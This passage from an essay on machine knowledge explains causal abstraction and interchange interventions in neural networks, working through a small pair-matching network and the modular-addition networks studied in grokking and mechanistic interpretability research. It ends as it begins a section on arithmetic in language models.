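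It is also meant to make "because it is true" precise. The working machine printed "valid" because the sentence came out true in all eight combinations, and a sentence of this sort is valid because it comes out true in every combination. Like the explanation of the pocket calculator's accuracy, this explanation is partly causal and partly mathematical, and for other algorithms the mathematical part may need a theorem. The machine does not have to know the theorem, just as Goldman's knower does not have to remember where they read about Lincoln. The three clauses leave open whether it also matters how the machine came to have a correct algorithm, which could have been a matter of luck.

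## A small network that compares two pairs

The implementation condition requires a network to carry out an algorithm, which takes more than a matching series of states. Early philosophical accounts of computation required only a mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of a program, in the right order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such a mapping exists for almost any object. On a stricter account, it also matters what would happen if somebody changed one of the states partway through. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop such an account in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and illustrate it with a network small enough to work through by hand.

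The network must decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A pair of triangles is like a pair of squares, and a triangle with a square is like a circle with a star, but a pair of triangles is not like a circle with a star. Psychologists use versions of this task because it involves a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can learn it, pigeons have not shown that they can, and some researchers have argued that neural networks could not learn it in a way that generalizes to new items.

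### The algorithm and the weights

The algorithm uses three identical logic gates. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. The four items, A₁ to A₄, are each 0 or 1. The first gate compares A₁ with A₂ and outputs B₁, and the second compares A₃ with A₄ and outputs B₂. The third compares B₁ with B₂ and outputs the answer C, where 1 means "alike".

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of four units each, and one output unit. Every unit after the inputs adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. In the weight matrices below, each row corresponds to a sending unit and each column to a receiving unit.

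```
W1 =  1  -1   0   0     W2 =  1  -1   1   0     W3 =   1
     -1   1   0   0           1  -1   1   0            1
      0   0   1  -1          -1   1   0   1        -0.99
      0   0  -1   1          -1   1   0   1        -0.99
```

The first hidden unit receives x₁ − x₂ and the second receives x₂ − x₁. Negative totals become zero, so both units are 0 if the first two items match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The third and fourth units do the same for the second pair. The first two units therefore add up to p, the size of the difference between the first two items, and the other two add up to q, the size of the difference between the last two. The second hidden layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q, and the output unit combines these into |p − q| − 0.99(p + q). An output of 0 means "alike", and a positive output means "not alike".

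| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Total | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not alike |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | alike |

At least one version of the paper gives the two −0.99 weights in the last matrix as +0.99, which would change the last total in the table to 1.98 and the answer to "not alike". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the network whose formula subtracts both differences, so the intended weights must be −0.99.

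If the items are only ever 0 or 1, weights of 0 would work just as well, because |p − q| alone gives the right answer. The −0.99 helps when the items can be other numbers. For example, neither of the pairs 1, 2 and 5, 9 matches, but their differences are 1 and 4, so |p − q| is 3. Subtracting 0.99 × 5 lowers the total to −1.95, and the network correctly outputs 0. It fails only when neither pair matches and one difference is more than 199 times the other. The network is therefore right about all whole numbers from 0 to 199, and tests in that range would find no errors, but it can go wrong at 200. Given 0, 1 and 0, 200, it reaches a total of 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and wrongly outputs "not alike".

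### Replacing one comparison with another

The network's correct answers do not show that it uses the three-gate algorithm. An interchange intervention tests this by copying part of the network's internal state from its run on one input, the source, into its run on another, the base. Suppose the base is 1, 1, 1, 0, the source is 0, 1, 0, 0, and the first two hidden units stand for B₁.

1. On the base, the algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so C = 0. On the source, B₁ = 0.
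2. Put the source's B₁ into the algorithm's run on the base. The third gate now compares 0 with 0 and outputs 1, so the prediction is "alike".
3. Run the network on both inputs. The first two hidden units are at 0, 0 on the base and at 0, 1 on the source.
4. Run the network on the base again, but overwrite those two units with 0, 1. The first hidden layer becomes 0, 1, 1, 0 and the second becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. The total is −1.98 and the output is 0, which means "alike", as predicted.

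The network now gives the wrong answer for the items it received, as it should if these two units carry the result of the first comparison. If the network had computed its answer by a route that bypassed them, the answer would still have been right.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the same procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, then adds the third. In a first run, on 1, 3 and 5, the partial sum is 4 and the total is 9. In a second run, on 4, 5 and 6, the partial sum is 9. If one part of the network holds the partial sum, copying that part from the second run into the first should make the network output 9 + 5, which is 14. If the part held only the first number, the network would output 4 + 3 + 5, which is 12.

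In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed this way of testing networks and applied it to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that a strong language model shared parts of the hypothesised algorithm's structure, while a simpler model shared none of it.

### The definition of causal abstraction

The formal definition treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that determines its value from the values of the others. Running the model means applying the rules, starting from the inputs. An intervention replaces the rules for some variables with fixed values.

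Let N be the network, M the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Two translations connect the models. One, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. M is a causal abstraction of N under these translations if, for every intervention i to which ω applies,

τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(M, ω(i)).

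On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, make it on the algorithm and run that. The two must always agree. Supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the equation covers ordinary questions as well as tampering. (The full definition also requires ω to preserve order: if one intervention includes another, its translation must include the other's.)

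The pairs network satisfies a more specific version called constructive abstraction. This requires an alignment map, which assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of units and a rule for reading the variable's value from them. A₁ to A₄ correspond to the four inputs. B₁ is 1 if the first two hidden units are equal and 0 if they differ, and B₂ depends on the other two units in the same way. C is 1 if the output is 0 or less. Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that every such map amounts to three operations. The first drops some of the network's variables, here the whole second hidden layer. The second merges units into groups, and the third merges values that the algorithm does not distinguish. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B₁ = 0, because the algorithm ignores which of two mismatched items was larger.

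The map's rule must apply only to values that the units take on some input. No input puts both units of a pair above zero. If a researcher forced the first two units to 1, 1, the rule would give B₁ = 1, a match, because the units are equal. But the rest of the network would receive p = 2 and treat the pair as mismatched. Interchange interventions always meet this restriction because they copy values from actual runs.

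Within that limit the match is perfect. With 16 possible inputs of zeros and ones, there are 256 ways to copy the first comparison from one input to another, 256 ways to copy the second, and 4,096 ways to replace both. Checking the four combinations of p and q is enough to cover them all, because everything after the first hidden layer depends only on p and q.

Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and they allow too many interventions to check them all. Researchers therefore report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With weights of −0.99, the pairs network scores 100%. With +0.99, it would score 75%, because the prediction would fail whenever both pairs ended up mismatched. If the base and the source are always the same input, the measure equals the share of right answers.

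### Finding the alignment

A poor choice of alignment can make a network fail the test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. One hidden unit holds 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, the other holds 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1.8. It is right for all four inputs. Suppose the first hidden unit stands for the first input. Copying that unit's value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should then give "true", but the units add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The other fifteen combinations of base and source give the right output, so the accuracy is about 94%.

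The alignment is wrong because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. If we treat the two activations as a point on a plane and rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Interchange interventions on these coordinates always give the predicted output.

Distributed alignment search trains a rotation of one layer's activations. A program applies the rotation and reserves some of the new coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. It copies the reserved coordinates from a source run into a base run, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Then it compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the disagreement. It repeats this for many pairs of base and source runs, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

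The 2023 paper tries this on a network that learned the pairs task from examples and solved it perfectly, including for items it had not met in training. The search found a rotation of the first hidden layer that reached 100% accuracy for the three-gate algorithm. A search through groups of individual units got no further than 60%, and the unit-by-unit alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%, where chance is about 50%. An algorithm that merely stores the first item and leaves all the comparing to the last step would solve the task just as well, but its best accuracy was only slightly above chance. The method can therefore distinguish algorithms that give identical answers. (The scores are for the same examples that trained the rotation, which makes them somewhat generous.)

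High accuracy can still mislead about what the coordinates hold. In a second experiment, BERT, an early language model, predicted whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. The search found coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further search split these coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the model had stored the two words separately rather than the result of comparing them. Trying to split the pairs network's coordinates in the same way failed, which is good evidence that they hold the result of comparing the items.

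Researchers disagree about how much freedom the alignment map should have. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit that computes the final answer from all four items in one step. It also compares the first pair, but nothing else in the circuit uses the result. No part of the circuit compares the second pair. We can still redescribe the circuit's states by counting the second comparison as 1 whenever the first comparison agrees with the final answer, and under this description the circuit matches the three-gate algorithm exactly. But "setting the first comparison to 1" now involves rewiring the part that computes the final answer so that it compares the second pair, which means the intervention itself adds the comparison the circuit lacked.

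Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it under some such redescription. They are inclined to think this is also sufficient when the aim is to explain one fixed behaviour, but they would restrict the maps further if the explanation has to predict what the system does with new inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. The implementation condition clearly needs some restriction on the maps, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Even rotations leave some room for this. Distributed alignment search did no better than chance on small untrained networks, but its accuracy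 rose when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input.

### What an intervention changes

When a researcher copies the partial sum 4 + 5 into the run on 1, 3 and 5, the network's representation of the partial sum changes from 4 to 9, but 1 + 3 is still 4. The researcher predicts an output of 14 by adding 9 and 5 in the usual way, so the prediction relies on arithmetic staying the same. If the network outputs 14, the experiment has shown that its output depends on an internal variable. No experiment could show that the output depends on the fact that 1 + 3 = 4, because nobody can change that fact.

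A researcher can make this part hold 9 and see what the network outputs, which avoids the problem with supposing that 2 + 3 is 6. But the truth-maker condition requires a causal connection with the fact itself, and these interventions establish causal connections only among the network's own states.

Interchange interventions also don't show that the algorithm is correct. With weights of +0.99, the pairs network would output "alike" only when both pairs match. It would be wrong about four of the 16 inputs, but it would still perfectly carry out an algorithm whose last gate checks that B₁ and B₂ are both 1, and every interchange intervention would confirm that algorithm. People have to prove outside the network that an algorithm gives the right answers. For the original three gates, the proof is almost immediate, because two pairs are alike exactly when comparing each pair gives the same result,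 and the third gate checks whether the results are the same. The network contains no version of this proof and works the same whether or not anyone has given it.

The definition relates the network's equations to the algorithm, and both are mathematical models. It applies to an actual machine only if the machine's chips compute those equations, which engineers have to establish by ordinary testing.

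### Whether the hidden units represent anything

Calling part of a network a representation of a sum, or of a match, assumes that the part is about something. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three criteria for representation from Harding's earlier work. An internal state represents a property, for a given task, if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

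The third and fourth hidden units carry information about whether the last two items are the same, because the units are equal exactly when those items match. The network uses this information, since replacing the units' values changes the answer in the way the algorithm predicts. The units can also misrepresent whether the items match. If both items are 1 and a researcher sets the units to 0 and 1, the units falsely indicate a mismatch, and the output is wrong as a result.

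Misrepresentation is harder to find when nobody interferes with the network. For zeros and ones, the units are always right. When the network makes its mistake about 0, 1 and 0, 200, the first hidden layer registers both mismatches correctly and the error arises later, so this is not an example either. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore imagine a network that fits the three-gate algorithm except that one mismatched pair puts it into the state that normally goes with a match. We could write a second algorithm that differs from the first only in counting that pair as a match, and the network would fit it perfectly. By the strict definition, the network carries out this second algorithm and its internal state is what the algorithm requires, even though it seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair.

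To call the state a misrepresentation, we have to prefer the first algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two possible reasons for preferring it. A larger system containing the network might treat the wrong output as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm might better predict what the network will do with new items.

The choice matters for the implementation condition because only the first algorithm is correct. If the network carries out that algorithm with an occasional slip, its other answers could still amount to knowledge, just as people who sometimes make mistakes in sums still know that 2 + 3 = 5. But if it carries out the second algorithm, none of its answers meets the condition, which requires an algorithm that gives the right answer to every question of the kind. We could make the other answers meet it by defining the kind to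 exclude the pair the network gets wrong, but the kind has to be fixed in advance, or the machine that is stuck on "valid" would qualify too.

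## Small networks that add modulo a prime

Researchers tested the pairs network for an algorithm they already had in mind. Usually, though, when a network learns from examples, they have to work out from its weights which algorithm it might be running. The most thorough work of this kind is on modular addition, in which counting returns to zero at a fixed number called the modulus. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock (10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12).

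### Memorising first, generalising later

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. It is a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112. Each number has its own symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest score counts as its answer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

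The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through them, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes, that accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this delayed improvement in 2022 and named it grokking.

The network gradually learned to add, although its accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which parts of the finished network did the adding, they looked for the same parts in copies saved earlier in training. These parts developed steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved. Removing everything else from a half-trained network improved its performance. Accuracy rose steeply when training removed what remained of the memorised answers.

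The removal depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A network needs smaller weights to add than to memorise thousands of separate answers, so weight decay favours adding. Without weight decay or some similar penalty, the networks never generalised.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found the same dependence in a simpler kind of network. They trained it on 80% of the pairs, with random answers for a tenth of them. Without weight decay, the network learned all its training answers, including the random ones, and got every unseen pair wrong. With moderate weight decay, it got nearly all the unseen pairs right and did not learn the random answers. With twice that amount, it failed to learn.

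They also explain why training finds the waves that are central to the mechanism. Adding a fixed number to every number on a clock face shifts them all round by the same amount, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape when shifted. Early in training, each frequency of wave in a hidden unit therefore grows or shrinks almost independently of the others. Weight decay sets a threshold for growth. Most units shrink to nothing. In the few that grow, one frequency comes to dominate, and which one depends on the random starting weights.

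### How the network adds

If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly round a circle, each corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. A total that passes a full turn starts again from zero, as modular addition requires. The numbers do not have to go round in order. At frequency k, each number sits k places further round than the one before, so the number n has the angle wn, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus.

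The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It carries out three steps for each frequency.

1. It looks up the positions of a and b on the circle, which are cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The first weights store these values.
2. It combines them into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
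   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
   The 512 hidden units share this work with attention, a step that mixes information from the two inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs.
3. It scores every candidate answer c by a third identity:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
   The last weights store cos(wc) and sin(wc).

The network then adds each candidate's scores over the five frequencies. The right answer has the highest total because it makes a + b − c zero or a multiple of the modulus, so the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at each frequency.

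Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With k = 1, each number is worth a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The position of 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the position of 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97 for its sine. These are the coordinates of 2. The scores depend only on how far each candidate is from 2:

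| Candidates | Distance from 2 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, which scores 1 while its neighbours score 0.62. Adding the second frequency widens the gap, because the right answer then scores 2 and its neighbours score 0.40.

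For a modulus of 113, the points on the circle are much closer together. The lowest frequency alone gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours a score of cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, so the gap is only about 0.0015. That would still be enough in exact arithmetic, but the formulas account for only 93% to 98% of the variation in the signals that the final step reads from the hidden units, and errors of that size would hide the gap.

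No other single frequency leaves a larger gap between the right answer and the best wrong one. Because 113 is prime, every frequency uses the same 113 points on the circle and only changes their order. Frequency 14 leaves the same gap of 0.0015, but its highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right one, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full turn. Frequency 35 gives those answers −0.99, which rules them out. Frequencies 14 and 35 both give high scores to answers 16 away (frequency 35 gives them 0.96), but frequency 52 gives them −0.65. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

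### The evidence from ablation

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a network's internal state to see whether the output depends on it. They measured the effect by the network's loss, which is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer. The trained network's loss was about 0.00000024, compared with about 4.7 for random guessing among 113 answers.

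According to the account, the final step uses ten numbers from the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten numbers halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values from the trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, and removing those frequencies also made them worse than guessing.

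These ablations are good evidence that the answers depend on the ten numbers and very little else. They do not yet test causal abstraction, because none of them copies a state from one run into another. Suppose a researcher copied the ten numbers from a run on 3 + 4 into a run on 50 + 20. If the account is right, the network should answer 7 instead of 70. The ablations make this outcome very likely, but it would show little about how the network adds, because the ten numbers already determine the answer by that stage. A network that had memorised the ten numbers for every pair would give the same result.

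A more demanding experiment would intervene at the first step, for example by replacing the position of 50 on the frequency-14 circle with the position of 3 and leaving the other four circles unchanged. If the network runs the algorithm, the frequency-14 wave in the scores should peak at 3 + 20 = 23 and the other four at 70. No ordinary input puts the network in this state, because there are only 113 possible first numbers but more than 18 billion ways to combine their positions on five circles. A memorised table would have entries only for the 113 combinations that occur, so there would be no reason to expect it to match the algorithm on the others.

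### What the mechanism adds when every answer is checkable

There are only 12,769 possible questions, so anyone with a computer can run them all and compare the network's answers with the correct sums. If they all match, the network is certainly accurate, and learning how it works inside could not make it more accurate.

Complete testing also weakens a common argument for examining a model's internals. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss a doctor deciding whether to trust an AI model's diagnosis of an unusual case. The model's record on earlier cases helps only if those cases are relevantly similar, and the doctor cannot tell which ones are without already understanding the disease. They conclude that trust has to rest on whatever inside the model produces its success. This argument is persuasive for medicine, but in modular addition the tests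 already cover every possible input.

It could also make the implementation condition trivial, so that it required only right answers. An algorithm might have a single step that takes a and b and outputs their sum. Any network that gets all 12,769 pairs right would match this algorithm under the definition of causal abstraction, because there are no intermediate variables to test. To avoid this, the algorithm must have intermediate steps that correspond to the network's internal states. Even so, a complete memorised table would be a correct method for this task, and whether it could give knowledge is a separate question.

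Knowing the mechanism still has advantages over checking every answer. Checking requires a list of correct sums from another source, so nobody could learn those sums from a network they had checked this way. The argument from the mechanism does not need that list, only evidence that the network computes the cosines accurately enough and the mathematical fact that the total score is highest at the right answer. The mechanism also explains why the network is right about the 70% of pairs left out of its training data, whereas a table of test results only records that it is.

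Researchers still need to check a network's answers after finding a correct mechanism in it. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks to add modulo 97 after giving 30% of the training pairs wrong answers. On unseen pairs, these networks scored 0.40%, below the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then measured each hidden unit's main frequency and the positions of its waves, and replaced its weights with perfect waves that matched. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. Applying the procedure to random weights showed that it could not produce such scores by itself.

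Swaroop supplied the perfect waves, but the frequencies and positions came from the networks, so most of a correct algorithm was present in weights that gave almost no correct answers. Queloz and Beckmann require that sound internal machinery also control the outputs. The third clause of the implementation condition has the same purpose, and it excludes these networks just as it excludes the machine with working circuits and a jammed printer.

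### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Running a network on every input proves exactly how accurate it is, but the proof is as long as the list of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of a network's mechanism to find shorter proofs.

They studied small transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest number gets most of the weight and the network copies it. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights and a mathematical argument that this guarantee holds for any weights. Wherever the explanation leaves out part of the network, the program calculates the minimum as if that part did as much harm as possible.

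A network of this kind has 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. One of the shorter proofs uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right about certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the original one. The program therefore needs to check only the simpler sequences. The next row's proofs rely on more of the mechanism and avoid even that. The figures are averages over 151 trained networks:

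| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is not perfectly accurate. When the explanation fitted a network more closely, proofs of the same length generally gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations in general. It counts an explanation as good if it improves the trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee.

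This shows more precisely what a mechanism adds. A table of arbitrary answers has no pattern for a proof to use, so the proof has to check every entry. A short proof with a strong guarantee is possible only if the network has structure that the proof can use. Such a proof is therefore evidence about how the network works, even though it proves something only about the network's answers.

The approach may not extend to large networks. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of several sets of weights with a simplified version. Each error was small, but the program had to allow for the worst possible combination of them. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why small errors in a network don't build up.

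### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied similar networks that add modulo 59 and argued that they use at least two different algorithms. They called the procedure described above the clock. Its second step requires multiplication, which attention can provide. They then fixed the attention so that it always treated the two inputs equally, and found a second algorithm, which they called the pizza.

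A pizza network starts with the same circle but averages the positions of a and b, which gives a point inside the circle, halfway between them. The line from the centre through this point has half the angle of a + b, or points in exactly the opposite direction. Doubling the angle gives the position of the sum in either case. The score for a candidate c is then

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The scores therefore shrink when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the right answer scores 0.90 and its neighbours score 0.56. For 5 + 1, the right answer scores only 0.22 and its neighbours score 0.14. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, so the method can't distinguish 1 + 7 from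 2 + 8. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the pizza is correct in exact arithmetic.

The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with fixed attention, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of this network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors came at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while that of a network with normal attention stayed at 100%.

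The doubling of the angle was a puzzle, because hidden units can only add up their inputs and turn negative totals into zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that together they approximate an integral. Each unit measures how far the midpoint lies in some direction φ, counts negative values as zero, and contributes to the score for c with a weight of about cos(wc + 2φ). If there were a unit for every direction, and leaving aside the distance factor, the contributions would add up to

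∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where the integral runs over a full turn. A few dozen directions approximate this well enough, just as a row of narrow rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

Yip and colleagues used this to prove a limit on the hidden layer's error without running all 3,481 pairs. They required only that the error be smaller than the quantity the layer computes, and the guarantee covers that layer's output, not the accuracy of the whole network. They also found that the network makes up for the pizza's weakness by using a second circle with twice the frequency, where numbers that were nearly opposite on the first circle are close together.

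McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders when divided by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder when divided by 91. For example, a sum that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, but of those below 91, only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

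A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the theorem does not apply directly. McCracken and colleagues replace each list with a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. At frequency 14, for example, the numbers 0, 8, 16, 97 and 105 are neighbours. Each hidden unit is active only for such sets or, in later layers, for combinations of them. One frequency narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours, and other frequencies eliminate all but one. In the example above, frequency 35 ruled out answers 8 away from the right one, and frequency 52 ruled out those 16 away.

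The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if m frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus n, and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9. Four random frequencies therefore give at least an even chance of a gap above 0.4. For a modulus of a million, twelve would do. The number of frequencies in trained networks does grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, both for transformers and for simpler networks without attention.

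In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published, including a supposed clock. In both the clock and the pizza network, the signals entering the hidden units lay almost entirely on a flat disc, the shape the pizza produces. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

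If they are right, the multiplication at the second step does not happen where Zhong and colleagues placed it. This would not affect the first and third steps, because a pizza network also arrives at the position of the sum and scores the candidates against it. The ten numbers that Nanda and colleagues found after the hidden layer fit either account.

It is less certain that there is only one algorithm. *Beyond Neural Collapse* calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity, and the 2026 paper lists seven studies that found it. But Zhong and colleagues, using a strict measure, found circles in only 34% of their one-layer transformers and about a tenth of the deeper ones, although all the networks they counted were completely accurate on held-out pairs. The others had arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Swaroop found cruder circles, in which the weights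 jump between two values instead of varying smoothly like a cosine. Both kinds of network use the same frequencies and the same rule for combining positions, so the cruder circles look like a variation on the same method.

A network can also seem to use an unfamiliar algorithm because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo 113 appeared to need nearly every frequency, which suggested a method unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the complexity disappears if the numbers go round the circle in a different order, as successive powers of one number. The network multiplies by adding exponents, and it uses waves to add them. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying 5 by 4 means adding the exponents, which gives 9, or 3 modulo 6. The answer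 is therefore 3³, which is 6 modulo 7, the same as 5 × 4 = 20 modulo 7.

### Whether the algorithm has to be unique

The implementation condition requires only that the network carry out some correct algorithm, so researchers do not have to settle on one description. This seems right, because the clock, the pizza and the approximate remainder method all give the correct sum for an odd prime modulus, and replacing one description with another would not make any of the answers lucky. Two of the descriptions may even both be true. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can write in several ways, and a program can carry out both the general procedure and one particular version of it.

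However, a network might fit a correct algorithm and an incorrect one equally well, and it would then be arbitrary to credit it with the correct one. A stronger condition would require every acceptable description of the network to describe a correct algorithm. For a network that answers all 12,769 questions correctly, this adds nothing if the descriptions fit exactly, because any algorithm that exactly matches the network gives the same correct answers.

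The stronger condition matters when nobody can test every input. For example, test results for the pairs network on whole numbers up to 199 would have fitted both a correct algorithm and the network's actual formula. In such cases it is reasonable to require either that the competing descriptions agree about the questions that matter or that further interventions rule out the incorrect descriptions.

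It also matters that all of these descriptions fit only approximately. Even if an algorithm is correct in exact arithmetic, a network that approximates it can make mistakes when its errors are larger than the gap between the best and second-best scores. The second clause of the condition must therefore require the network to follow the algorithm closely enough that both give the same answer the highest score. Testing every input can establish this for the prime 113, but larger tasks would need proofs like those of Gross and colleagues.

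Some descriptions are also too general to be correct or incorrect. The approximate remainder method does not specify which frequencies to use, and some choices fail. With a modulus of 66, a network that used only frequency 11 could identify a sum's remainder on division by 6 but could not distinguish 1 from 7. To show that a network meets the condition, researchers must specify which frequencies it uses as well as what it does with them.

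## Language models that add by combining partial rules

The networks that add modulo a prime learned only that task, and weight decay pushed them towards a compact method. A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and nothing in that training requires a single procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four language models and concluded that there wasn't one. On their account, the models combine many partial rules, each of which applies to some questions and narrows down the answer without settling it. This is a problem for the implementation condition, which requires an algorithm that gives the right answer to every question of a kind.

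### Neurons that respond to patterns

The four models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, released between 2021 and 2024. The questions were bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and any of the four basic operations. The models had to produce each answer in a single step, without writing out any working.

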